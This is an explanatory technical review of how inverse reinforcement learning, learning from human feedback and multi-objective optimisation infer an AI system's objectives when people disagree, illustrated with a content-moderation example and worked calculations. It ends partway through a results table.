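# Learning an AI system's objectives when people dispute them: inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback and multi-objective optimisation

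## Rewards, trade-offs and disputed objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The reward stands in for what people want from the system, and somebody has to supply it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A system that removes posts from a social network has no such score, and the people concerned may want different things from it or be unable to express what they want as a formula. Researchers have three families of methods for such cases. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what people do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback infers it from people's judgements of what the system does. Multi-objective optimisation keeps several rewards separate and computes the trade-offs between them. Each supplies something the others lack, so there is reason to combine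 them, but all three have problems when people disagree about the goals.

### Policies, rewards and trade-offs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the basic terms with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. At each step, the situation is the current temperature and the action is to have the heater on or off. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each situation, such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise". A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of situations and actions. A *reward function* is a rule for scoring each action in each situation; Lambert's gives 1 point while the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of these points over a trajectory. If the room passes through 66, 68, 70 and 71 degrees, the return is 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Because rooms and users are partly unpredictable, learning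 aims for the highest average return. The same terms apply to chatbots, where the situation is the user's prompt, the action is the whole answer, and a trajectory is usually a single step long.

Most practical problems involve more than one objective. A dam, for example, should produce power, supply farmers with water and prevent floods. Engineers commonly combine such goals into one reward function, train the system, and adjust the function until the system's behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this "a semi-blind manual process". They also object that it makes engineers guess at trade-offs that somebody else should decide, which for the dam would be a government.

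The alternative is a *reward vector*, a list of reward functions, one for each objective. Every policy then has a list of average returns, and two policies may have no natural ranking, since one can be better for power and the other for flood safety. *Scalarisation* turns the list into one number. The simplest kind, *linear scalarisation*, multiplies each return by a *weight*, which sets how much that objective counts, and adds the results. The weights are positive and sum to 1.

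A content-moderation system could follow one of three policies. The permissive policy A removes almost nothing, the strict policy C removes anything that might hurt someone, and the mixed policy B lies in between. The scores below are invented and show each policy's average return on two objectives.

| Policy | Free expression | Harm prevention | Weighted sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
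| A, permissive | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| B, mixed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C, strict | 0 | 10 | 3 |

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no other available policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Policies A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal. A has the highest score on free expression and C has the highest on harm prevention. B scores 4 on both objectives, and neither of the others matches it on both, because A scores 0 on harm prevention and C scores 0 on free expression. The three policies form the *Pareto front*, the set of all Pareto-optimal policies. A fourth policy that scored 3 on free expression and 4 on harm prevention would not be on the front, because B scores the same on harm prevention and higher on free expression.

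The last column shows what a person who cares mostly about free expression would choose. For A the sum is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, for B it is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 4, and for C it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. Policy A wins. (B scores 4 under any weights and never comes first, which is a known weakness of weighted sums.)

### What each method takes in and returns

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from *demonstrations*, trajectories that a person produced by doing the task. For moderation, these could be an experienced moderator's logs of each post, its context and what the moderator did with it. The method also needs a description of the possible situations, the available actions and how one situation leads to the next. It returns a reward function that best explains the behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the reverse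 of ordinary reinforcement learning, which takes a reward and produces behaviour. The central difficulty, identified in the early paper *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), is that a large set of reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts from people's judgements, usually *comparisons* of which of two trajectories or answers is better. In the experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and picked the better clip. Their choices trained a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how people would score an output, while a policy was trained to score well on it. The contractors then compared new clips from the improving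 policy. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function by hand. The method produces both a reward model and a policy, and it suits tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it.

The step from comparisons to scores rests on the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that the probability of preferring one item to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of items x and y, then

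P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x) − r(y)])).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. If 70% of raters prefer A to C, for example, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Some versions multiply the difference by a *rationality parameter*, written β, which represents how reliably a person chooses the better option. At β = 0 both options are equally likely to be chosen, and at a high β the better option is nearly always chosen. Doubling β has the same effect on the predictions as doubling every score, so we cannot tell from comparisons alone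 whether a rater is reliable with mild preferences or unreliable with strong ones.

*Multi-objective optimisation* takes a reward vector that somebody has already written, again with a description of the setting, and returns one or more policies. If the weights on the objectives are known and fixed, Hayes and colleagues recommend computing the one policy that is best under those weights. If the weights are unknown or likely to change, they recommend computing a set of policies, such as the Pareto front, and letting people choose from it afterwards. For the dam, a local council could choose among finished plans by comparing their consequences.

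### Four situations that look like disagreement

Suppose 100 moderators each compare the results of policies A and C, and 70 prefer A and 30 prefer C. Those 30 may have chosen C for quite different reasons.

*Error or noise.* Some annotators who disagree may have misread the question or lost concentration. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however large the difference between the clips. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory of measurement error from survey research to sort labelling mistakes by origin. Some items are ambiguous enough to mislead everybody. Some mistakes are momentary, as when an annotator agrees once that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is and later denies it. Others persist. An annotator without medical knowledge may always reject the true claim that vitamin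 D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. Consistent disagreement therefore doesn't prove that a person holds different values.

*Different weights on agreed values.* The thirty may accept every score in the table but weigh free expression at 0.3 and harm prevention at 0.7. Their sums are then 3 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *value system* for the relative importance a person or group gives to each value. More information would not settle such a dispute. Hayes and colleagues contrast it with error, using the example of a household robot that destroys a vase because swerving would have raised the probability of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner may reply that the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, which is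 a dispute about facts. Or the owner may accept the estimate but think the risk worth taking to save the vase, which is a dispute about weights.

*Different meanings of the same value.* The *grounding* of a value is what its name means in practice. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a person's grounding of "harm prevention" as the order in which that person would rank trajectories if harm prevention were all that counted. Suppose some moderators share the majority's weights of 0.7 and 0.3 but count it as lost expression when unchecked abuse drives people out of the conversation. They might give policy A only 4 points for free expression instead of 10. Its weighted sum then drops to 2.8, below C's 3, so they join the thirty in ranking C above A, although their first choice is B, with 4. For them A is no longer Pareto-optimal, since B equals it on free expression and beats it on harm prevention.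 A dispute about meaning can therefore change which policies belong on the Pareto front, and adjusting the weights cannot undo that change. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a near-consensus on what values mean within a society and give medicine as an example. The assumption looks less safe for content moderation, where much of the argument is about what counts as harm.

*A missing or undefined objective.* Some of the thirty may care about something that neither column records, such as whether users receive a reason and a right of appeal, which C might offer. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for cases where people's choices depend on the options and something else, while the learned reward depends only on the options. Other moderators may have no settled view of what a good result would be. The contractors of Christiano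 and colleagues could mark two clips as impossible to compare, but the researchers excluded those answers from the data, so the reward model was never trained on the only kind of reply that points to an undefined goal.

Nobody can tell from a count of seventy to thirty which of these happened. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a precise version of this for anonymous, forced-choice comparisons. The thirty votes for C may come from thirty people who firmly prefer it. They may also come from a population in which 40 people prefer A, nobody prefers C, and the other 60 have no preference but must choose, and so split evenly. Or they may come from 100 identical people who each choose A with a probability of 70%. All three populations produce the same data on average, but the first calls for respecting a minority, the second for asking a better question, and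 the third for averaging out the noise. Asking the same person twice exposes random answers, and a "no preference" button exposes the undecided. Neither method can distinguish between a difference in weights, a difference in meaning, a missing objective and the mistake about vitamin D, because all four produce stable answers.

Annotators often disagree in the data that companies and universities use to train chatbots. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgements behind two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which hold about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of answers. Annotators clearly diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these cases and attributed 14% of those from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2 at least partly to errors in the answers. Preferences about length played a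 part in 38% and 44%, and prompts that left the task open in 20% and 22% (one case can have several causes). These results are good evidence against treating disagreement as noise, but weaker evidence about contested values, because much of the divergence concerned length and layout, and the researchers who sorted the cases agreed with one another only moderately.

### Why each method falls short alone

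As Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) point out in *MORAL*, IRL and RLHF typically produce a single reward function. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this amounts to treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one shared truth. Suppose half the moderators weight the two values at 0.7 and 0.3, and so rank the policies A, B, C, while the other half weight them at 0.3 and 0.7, and so rank the policies C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for the three policies are equal. The reward model represents the moderators as indifferent between the policies, although every moderator prefers some to others. In practice, reward models often don't reflect even a tie. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models favoured one answer about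 as decisively when annotators diverged as when they agreed, even after training on every individual judgement. Pooling the moderators' logs for IRL would cause the same problem, since one reward function would have to fit two incompatible patterns of behaviour.

A single learned score also does not show how much each value contributed to it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular values. For example, a moderator who disputes a decision cannot see how much of its score came from free expression and how much from harm prevention.

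Multi-objective optimisation keeps those ingredients apart, but a designer must first fill in the columns of the table. This requires turning "harm prevention" into a rule that scores moderation decisions, and people may disagree about what that rule should be. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, add that if the system is to take account of everyone it affects, the objectives must cover every aspect that any of them considers relevant. Most research handles two to four objectives, while a system built on one well-known psychological theory of basic human values would need ten. The Pareto front also doesn't determine which of its members to choose, so the moderators would still have to choose between A, B and C.

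These methods partly fill each other's gaps, and Peschl and colleagues built MORAL to exploit this. Their system uses IRL to turn each expert's demonstrations into one component of a reward vector, then learns the components' weights from pairwise comparisons. Nobody has to write the components by hand, and the system keeps the experts' conflicting judgements as separate scores. But each component represents an expert rather than a value. If two moderators' components differ, MORAL does not show whether one of them made mistakes, gives harm more weight, defines harm differently, or cares about appeals. Somebody has to find that out another way, preferably before training begins.

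## Finding out what is in dispute

Each of the four kinds of disagreement needs its own response. More labels average out random error. A difference in weights needs a decision about whose weights count. A difference in meaning needs separate reward functions, and a missing objective needs a new column in the table. Most of the diagnosis requires only asking the people who label the data some extra questions.

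### A test for each kind of disagreement

The designer can use *repeated labels* to detect noise, showing each moderator the same pair of results twice, far enough apart that the moderator doesn't remember the first answer. The three populations that could each produce a 70 to 30 split between A and C repeat their answers at different rates. Seventy firm supporters of A and thirty of C all give the same answer twice. With forty firm supporters of A and sixty undecided people, 70% are expected to repeat their answer, because half of the undecided do so by chance. With a hundred people who each choose A with a probability of 70%, the expected share is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Real groups are mixtures of these, so it helps to repeat several pairs per person to see which individuals are unreliable.

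Repeating a question does not reveal a mistake that someone makes every time, but the designer can test for one by supplying the missing fact and asking again. For example, a moderator who keeps approving a post may not know that an ordinary-looking phrase in it is a slur in some communities. If the moderator's answer changes after an explanation, the disagreement was about facts. Both sides have to accept the information, or the designer is persuading people instead of finding out why they disagree.

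*Per-value labels* separate disagreements about how much values matter from disagreements about what they mean. The moderators compare the same policies on free expression alone, then on harm prevention alone, then overall. If they agree on each value but differ overall, they probably weigh the values differently. They disagree about what a value means if their comparisons differ on that value alone.

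The choice of pairs determines whether the disagreement shows up. The moderators who give policy A only 4 points for free expression instead of 10 still prefer it to C on that value, as everyone else does, because C scores 0. Only a comparison between A and B reveals the difference, because most moderators clearly prefer A on free expression while this group rates the two equally.

*Written reasons and interviews* can reveal missing objectives. One sign that they are needed is a choice that no weights could explain. Suppose policy D scores 3 on free expression and 4 on harm prevention, while policy B scores 4 on both. A moderator who agrees with those scores but consistently prefers D must care about something else. If D gives users a right of appeal, that may be the reason, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. Interviews should also include people who don't label data, such as users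 whose posts were removed or who left the network because of abuse.

### What people ask for in their own words

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues gathered a large set of free-text answers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including census-representative samples from the UK and the US, and sought out value-laden and controversial topics. They gave no guidelines on what makes a good chatbot answer. They linked each rating to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can check whether a disagreement is tied to particular people or particular topics.

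One question in the survey asked participants to write two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave. The 1,500 replies came from 75 countries and averaged 40 words. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the replies by the values mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49%, followed by friendly helpfulness (23%), usefulness and politeness (22% each), and protection from danger (21%).

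Those percentages probably exaggerate how much people differ. Someone who writes forty words about accuracy has not rejected politeness, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that the replies show only what was at the top of people's minds. Opposite requests are better evidence of disagreement. About 15% of participants mentioned how human-like a model should be; of these, 57% wanted it to seem human, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. About 11% mentioned safety restrictions on what a model may discuss, with 65% in favour and 23% against. Some opponents called the restrictions censorship.

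The replies also show that people can ask for the same thing but disagree about what it means. Most people who asked for truth wrote only something like "factual" or "accurate". Of those who elaborated, some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides of a question so that they could judge for themselves, some wanted claims that had passed peer review, and others wanted knowledge even when it is unpopular. On a disputed medical claim, a model that reports only the expert consensus would satisfy those who asked for consensus and disappoint those who wanted all sides.

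Other conflicts may disappear once people can state conditions. One participant wanted a model that never sounds human "unless otherwise asked", which is compatible with another person's wish for warmth on request. People can't express such a condition by choosing between two answers, so two people who could accept the same policy may appear to disagree.

People's choices can also contradict what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates why a designer shouldn't read a preference for an inaccurate answer as indifference to accuracy.

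A weakness of free text is that somebody has to sort the replies into categories. Two people who coded the same tenth of the replies reached an agreement of only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement seems to have come from stable differences in how they read categories such as "helpful". A language model agreed with the main coder about as well (0.55), though it assigned categories more liberally. When a model also invented the categories, they became too broad or redundant as the replies accumulated. It seems sensible to use at least two human coders and to check doubtful readings with the people who wrote the replies.

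### Goals that resist definition

People who mean different things by "truthful" may be arguing about one concept, or they may be using one word for several. The philosopher Gallie (1956) tried to distinguish these cases in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. He imagines a game like skittles in which each team has its own style of bowling, one built on speed, another on direction, another on spin. The game has no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. Each team's supporters can point to real merits in its play, and no general principle ranks speed against direction, so they go on disputing who the champions are.

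Gallie calls a concept *essentially contested* when it meets five conditions. It expresses approval of some achievement. The achievement has several parts. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders. What counts as the achievement can change unpredictably with circumstances. Finally, each side knows that others contest its use of the concept and has some grasp of their criteria. Gallie holds that such disputes are genuine and rest on respectable arguments, although no argument can resolve them. If he is right, collecting more labels or writing longer guidelines will not produce the one correct definition.

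Gallie sets two further conditions to answer the possible objection that the teams are playing different games under one name. All sides must accept the authority of the same original example, and their rivalry must plausibly help to preserve or develop what was good in it. His main political case is democracy. To some people it means mainly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, to others equal access to political office, and to others continuous participation by citizens. All of them can appeal to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Gallie leaves open whether their competition improves democracy or only worsens conflict.

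In moderation, a designer can check the condition about a shared example by asking both sides for past decisions that they all regard as good protection from harm. If they can name some, they are probably arguing about one value, and the designer has reason to keep their rival versions under one heading. If they can't, "harm prevention" may be two objectives, and giving them separate names could end part of the argument.

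Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, took a similar view of public policy, calling its problems "wicked" and those of science "tame". They argued that a society with many values has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, so a policy cannot be correct or false. They saw no sense in speaking of optimal solutions "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". Multi-objective optimisation depends on such qualifications. Policy A is optimal for someone who accepts both columns of the table and the weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and calling it optimal without stating those conditions would hide what is in dispute.

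Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply this argument to the design of AI systems in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish *normative uncertainty*, where the system has yet to learn the right standard, from *normative indeterminacy*, where no prior standard or consensus exists for it to learn. They argue that research on learning human values tends to assume normative uncertainty. They borrow the idea of *parity* from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par when they matter to a similar degree, but neither is better and they are not equal. Chang calls a decision between such options a hard choice. She wrote about individual decisions, and Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political.

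Designers can use philosophers' test for parity in a labelling exercise. Suppose a moderator presses "no preference" between policies A and C. The designer then improves A a little, for example by fixing a bug that occasionally deletes harmless posts, and asks again. If A and C had been equal in value, the moderator should now prefer the improved A. If the moderator still has no preference, the two were not equal, and a reward model that gives them the same score misrepresents this person. The improvement has to be large enough to notice but small compared with the differences between the policies.

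Dobbe and colleagues also link three views of vague terms to three kinds of feedback. Their example is the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap:

- On one view an exact number exists and people merely don't know it. Designers who think this way collect preferences in order to find the boundary.
- On another view no fact settles the number, and no scheme can represent everybody's values. Its supporters favour refusal, the outright rejection of a system's specification.
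- On a third view the boundary is whatever a community agrees on. Work in this spirit measures whether a system's outcomes are fair to different groups.

Dobbe and colleagues consider each kind of feedback insufficient alone, and they want developers to allow dissent, meaning feedback that challenges the specification itself. Ordinary comparisons don't allow it, because a moderator who thinks the network should not use automatic removal at all must still choose between A and C.

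When no single definition is right, a designer can use several at once. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) did this for the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, which have to generate electricity, supply farms with water and protect Hanoi from floods. These aims conflict because flood protection requires low reservoirs in the monsoon season, while power production benefits from full ones. The researchers wrote four versions of the problem, which differed in their objectives, their constraints and their formulas for the same objective. Some formulas scored a plan by its average result and others by its worst. The researchers searched for the best plans under each version, then scored those plans with the other versions' formulas.

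The cross-scoring showed that plans that minimised expected flood damage increased the risk of catastrophic floods, to the benefit of power production. This can happen because expected damage is an average. In an invented example, a plan with a 50% chance of a flood costing 10 has an expected damage of 5, while a plan with a 1% chance of a flood costing 400 has an expected damage of 4. The second plan scores better even though it exposes the city to a disaster. Worst-case formulas did not solve this, because they were too unstable to represent the trade-offs well.

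A moderation team could likewise measure "harm prevention" as the average harm per post, the worst harm to any one user, and the share of targeted users who leave. If policies A, B and C rank in the same order under all three measures, the moderators don't need to agree on a definition to choose among them. If the order changes, they know which decision depends on the definition. The method needs a way to predict each policy's results, such as the river model that Quinn and colleagues used, and it covers only the framings that someone has written down.

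### Measuring conflict between objectives before training

Disputes about weights matter only where different answers are best for different objectives. If the same answer is nearly always best for both of two objectives, people with opposite weights will nearly always choose the same answer. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) tested whether two measurements that take little compute can identify such cases before training.

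The *preference-pair conflict rate* is the share of answer pairs, excluding ties, that two objectives rank in opposite order. The *score correlation* is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on the same answers. To measure it, researchers use a reference model, which has been trained to imitate good answers but not yet trained on comparisons. This model answers 400 prompts, and a reward model scores each answer on both objectives. In the moderation example, free expression and harm prevention rank all three pairs of policies in opposite order, so the conflict rate is 1, and the correlation between the two columns is −0.97.

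Tsoi and Dönmez studied seven pairs of objectives, each combining helpfulness with one other quality. Four pairs came from HelpSteer, where people had scored each quality separately, and three from UltraFeedback, where the language model GPT-4 had done so. For each pair, they used a method called MODPO to train a series of models with different weights on helpfulness, and compared them with the reference model. They tested verbosity twice, once rewarding longer answers and once shorter ones, making eight settings in total. The results below are for their main length limit on training examples, 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

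| Helpfulness paired with | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved | Score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HelpSteer (human labels)** | | | |
| Correctness | 0.027 | all | 0.981 |
| Coherence | 0.067 | all | 0.911 |
| Complexity | 0.202 | two of five | 0.095 |
| Verbosity, longer answers | 0.226 | one of six | −0.162 |
| Verbosity, shorter answers | 0.774 | none | 0.162 |
| **UltraFeedback (AI labels)** | | | |
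| Instruction-following | 0.164 | none | 0.879 |
| Honesty | 0.181 | none | 0.854 |
| Truthfulness | 0.192 | none | 0.810 |

On HelpSteer the measurements predicted the results well. The more correct answer and the more helpful answer differed in only 2.7% of pairs. Both scores improved at every weight, so there would be no point in arguing over how to weight them. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, for example, the correctness score rose from 0.636 to 0.706 and the helpfulness score from 0.621 to 0.702.

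Concision, by contrast, conflicted with helpfulness in 77.4% of pairs, and no weight clearly improved both. Answers were short at low weights on helpfulness and helpful at high weights. At a weight of 0.4 both average scores did improve, but helpfulness rose by only 0.007, and Tsoi and Dönmez evidently did not count such a small gain. They do count the same weight as a success with a shorter training limit of 512 tokens.

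The measurements failed to predict the results on UltraFeedback. All three pairs of objectives had high correlations and fairly low conflict rates, yet every model scored worse than the reference model on the second objective. The models also became long-winded and repetitive. One of the models trained for instruction-following averaged 972 words per answer, compared with 234 for the reference model, and 97% of its answers repeated a four-word sequence.

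Tsoi and Dönmez then regenerated the answers from the same models, with settings that suppress repetition. The UltraFeedback answers shrank by more than half, and their scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The HelpSteer answers also shrank by about half, but their scores moved by at most 0.036. The average scores for helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following were now higher than those of a reference model under the same settings at every weight, while truthfulness remained lower throughout. So length and repetition account for much of the apparent conflict, but perhaps not all of it. Tsoi and Dönmez add that the new settings also changed the content of the answers and that the same reward model scored both versions, so settling the cause would require an independent evaluator.

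The failure may be related to the use of AI labels. Tsoi and Dönmez note that GPT-4's scores follow length more closely than the human scores do, and that HelpSteer has a separate column for verbosity. But they used only one dataset with AI labels and one with human labels, and trained a different base model on each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. They also trained each model only once. Their results don't establish a safe cut-off for the conflict rate, because complexity, at 0.202, improved together with helpfulness at two weights, while honesty, at a lower 0.181, did so at none.

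Both measurements of conflict between objectives assume that people agree on what each objective means. If moderators disagree about what counts as harm, a conflict rate computed from their pooled labels may not match any moderator's view. It is better to compute the rate separately for each group of moderators, which requires a record of who gave each label, as in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

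### A procedure for the designer

1. Ask a sample of people the same questions twice, with a "no preference" button. If many answers change, improve the question or collect more labels before drawing any conclusion about values.
2. Give those who answer consistently the undisputed facts that bear on the case, and ask again. Treat answers that change as corrected mistakes.
3. Collect labels for each value separately, on pairs that cover the whole range of options. If people agree on every value and differ overall, go to step 6.
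4. If they differ on a single value, ask for cases that all of them accept as good examples. Where such cases exist, write down the rival definitions and score every policy on each. Where none exist, consider splitting the value into two objectives.
5. Look for choices that no weights could explain. Ask those people for their reasons, interview others whom the system affects, add any missing objective and return to step 3.
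6. For a remaining dispute about weights, measure the conflict rate and the score correlation for each group. If conflict is low and correlation high, train one model for both objectives and check its answers for length and repetition. If conflict is high, more labels will not settle the dispute, and somebody with the authority to do so has to decide whose weights count.

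## Inferring objectives from behaviour

A network's logs record what its moderators did, often over thousands of posts, whereas labels and interviews record what people say about a decision. Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate from such logs how much weight a person gives each objective. The designer has to choose the candidate objectives and assume something about how reliably people pursue them, and both choices affect the estimate, sometimes more than the data do.

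### Running a weighted sum backwards

Ng and Russell assume a known environment and a known expert policy, and look for a reward function under which no other policy has a higher return than the expert's. Many reward functions meet this condition, so early methods picked the one under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. For an expert who always picks policy A, that rule gives free expression a weight of 1, because A then leads the next-best policy by 6 points. The expert's actual weights may be 0.7 and 0.3, under which A also wins, but by only 3 points.

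The search becomes much easier if the designer already has a list of *features*, numbers that describe each action in each situation. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features. A policy's *feature expectations* are its average totals for each feature over a trajectory. Adding up weighted sums step by step gives the same result as adding up each feature first and applying the weights at the end, so

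return = w₁ × (expected total of feature 1) + w₂ × (expected total of feature 2) + …

In the moderation example, the features are the two reward functions and the feature expectations are the two columns of the table. *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) points out that the return is then a linear scalarisation. Multi-objective optimisation looks for the best policy given the weights, and IRL with known features does the reverse, looking for the weights given the policy.

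Kitaoka and Eto (2023), in *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization*, formulate the inverse problem as minimising the gap between the highest weighted sum that any policy can reach and the weighted sum of the expert's policy. The algorithm starts with guessed weights, finds the best policy under them, and shifts weight towards the features on which the expert scores higher than that policy. Suppose the expert picks A, which scores 10 for free expression and 0 for harm prevention, while C scores 0 and 10. If the first guess is 0.3 for free expression and 0.7 for harm prevention, the best policy is C, with 7 points against A's 3, so the gap is 4. A's scores minus C's are +10 and −10. Adding 0.01 times that difference changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, and a second step changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, where A and C tie and the gap is zero.

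Kitaoka and Eto prove that the gap gets arbitrarily close to its minimum if the steps shrink towards zero slowly enough, but not that the algorithm finds the expert's weights. Here every expression weight from 0.5 to 1 gives a gap of zero, and the algorithm stops at the first one it reaches.

### Allowing for mistakes

Real experts don't always choose the best option. *Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for this by giving every trajectory some probability. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the derivation. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, so that it assumes nothing beyond those averages. The solution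 is

P(trajectory) = exp(w · f) / Z(w),

where f is the list of the trajectory's feature totals, w · f is their weighted sum, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best weights make the demonstrations as probable as possible. That means maximising the log-likelihood, the sum of w · f − log Z(w) over the demonstrations. Its slope is the demonstrations' feature totals minus the totals that the current weights predict, so learning stops when the two match.

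With only two options and a rationality parameter β, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose an expert picks A over C three times in four. If w is the weight on free expression, A scores 10w and C scores 10(1 − w), so A leads by 20w − 10. Odds of three to one require β(20w − 10) = ln 3, or about 1.099, which gives

w = 0.5 + 1.099 / (20β).

The expert's estimated weight on free expression is 0.555 if β is 1 and 0.775 if β is 0.2. As with comparisons, the choices alone don't show which estimate is right.

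The two estimates can lead to different decisions. At 0.555, C comes second with 4.45 points and B last with 4. At 0.775, B comes second and C last with 2.25. Suppose engineers then develop a policy that scores 6 on free expression and 9 on harm prevention. The new policy scores higher than A under the first estimate, by 7.3 to 5.6, but lower under the second, by 6.7 to 7.8.

When the objectives' weights must sum to 1, a wrong β changes the balance between the objectives. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that under the standard noisy-choice model, a wrong β leaves the learned ranking of policies intact. Both hold because the paper's reward functions can grow or shrink to absorb the error, while weights with a fixed sum cannot.

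### Learning a reward by telling expert and policy apart

Z(w) is a sum over every possible trajectory, which makes maximum-entropy IRL expensive in large problems. *Adversarial IRL* avoids the sum by training two models against each other. One is the policy. The other is a *discriminator*, which sees an action and estimates the probability that it came from the expert. The discriminator has the form

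D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π],

where f is now a learned score for the action in that situation and π is the probability that the policy would take it. The policy's reward for the action is ln D − ln(1 − D), which is positive when the action looks more like the expert's.

Suppose the expert removes a certain kind of post 60% of the time and the policy removes it 20% of the time. For removal, a well-trained discriminator has exp(f) = 0.6, so D is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, and the reward is ln 3, about 1.1. For leaving the post up, D is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third, and the reward is about −0.7. The policy therefore learns to remove more such posts. Once it removes 60% of them, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero for both actions, but the learned score f remains as an account of the expert's objective. The designer no longer has to list features, but f is usually a neural network, so nobody can read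 from it how much free expression counted.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models, for which a demonstration is a good answer to a prompt. The method pairs each demonstration with an answer from the current model and treats the demonstration as the preferred one, so no human has to compare answers. It trains a reward model on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry formula. The language model then learns to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started, and the cycle repeats with its new answers.

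In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned from 10,000 demonstrations to summarise posts. When the model simply imitated the demonstrations, GPT-4o picked its summaries over the demonstrator's 24% of the time. The IRL method raised this to 33%. But the demonstrator was a 6.9-billion-parameter model already trained with RLHF, so its summaries reflected many human comparisons. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a reward can be recovered from such summaries than that human comparisons are unnecessary.

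The second experiment used a dialogue dataset and a 7-billion-parameter model. After two rounds, the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.37 to 6.60. The researchers also tested the reward model on pairs of answers of known quality:

| Share of pairs ranked correctly | Before | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 37.3% | 79.6% |
| Difficult chat | 50.1% | 62.7% |
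| Reasoning | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 48.9% |
| Average | 55.9% | 69.8% |

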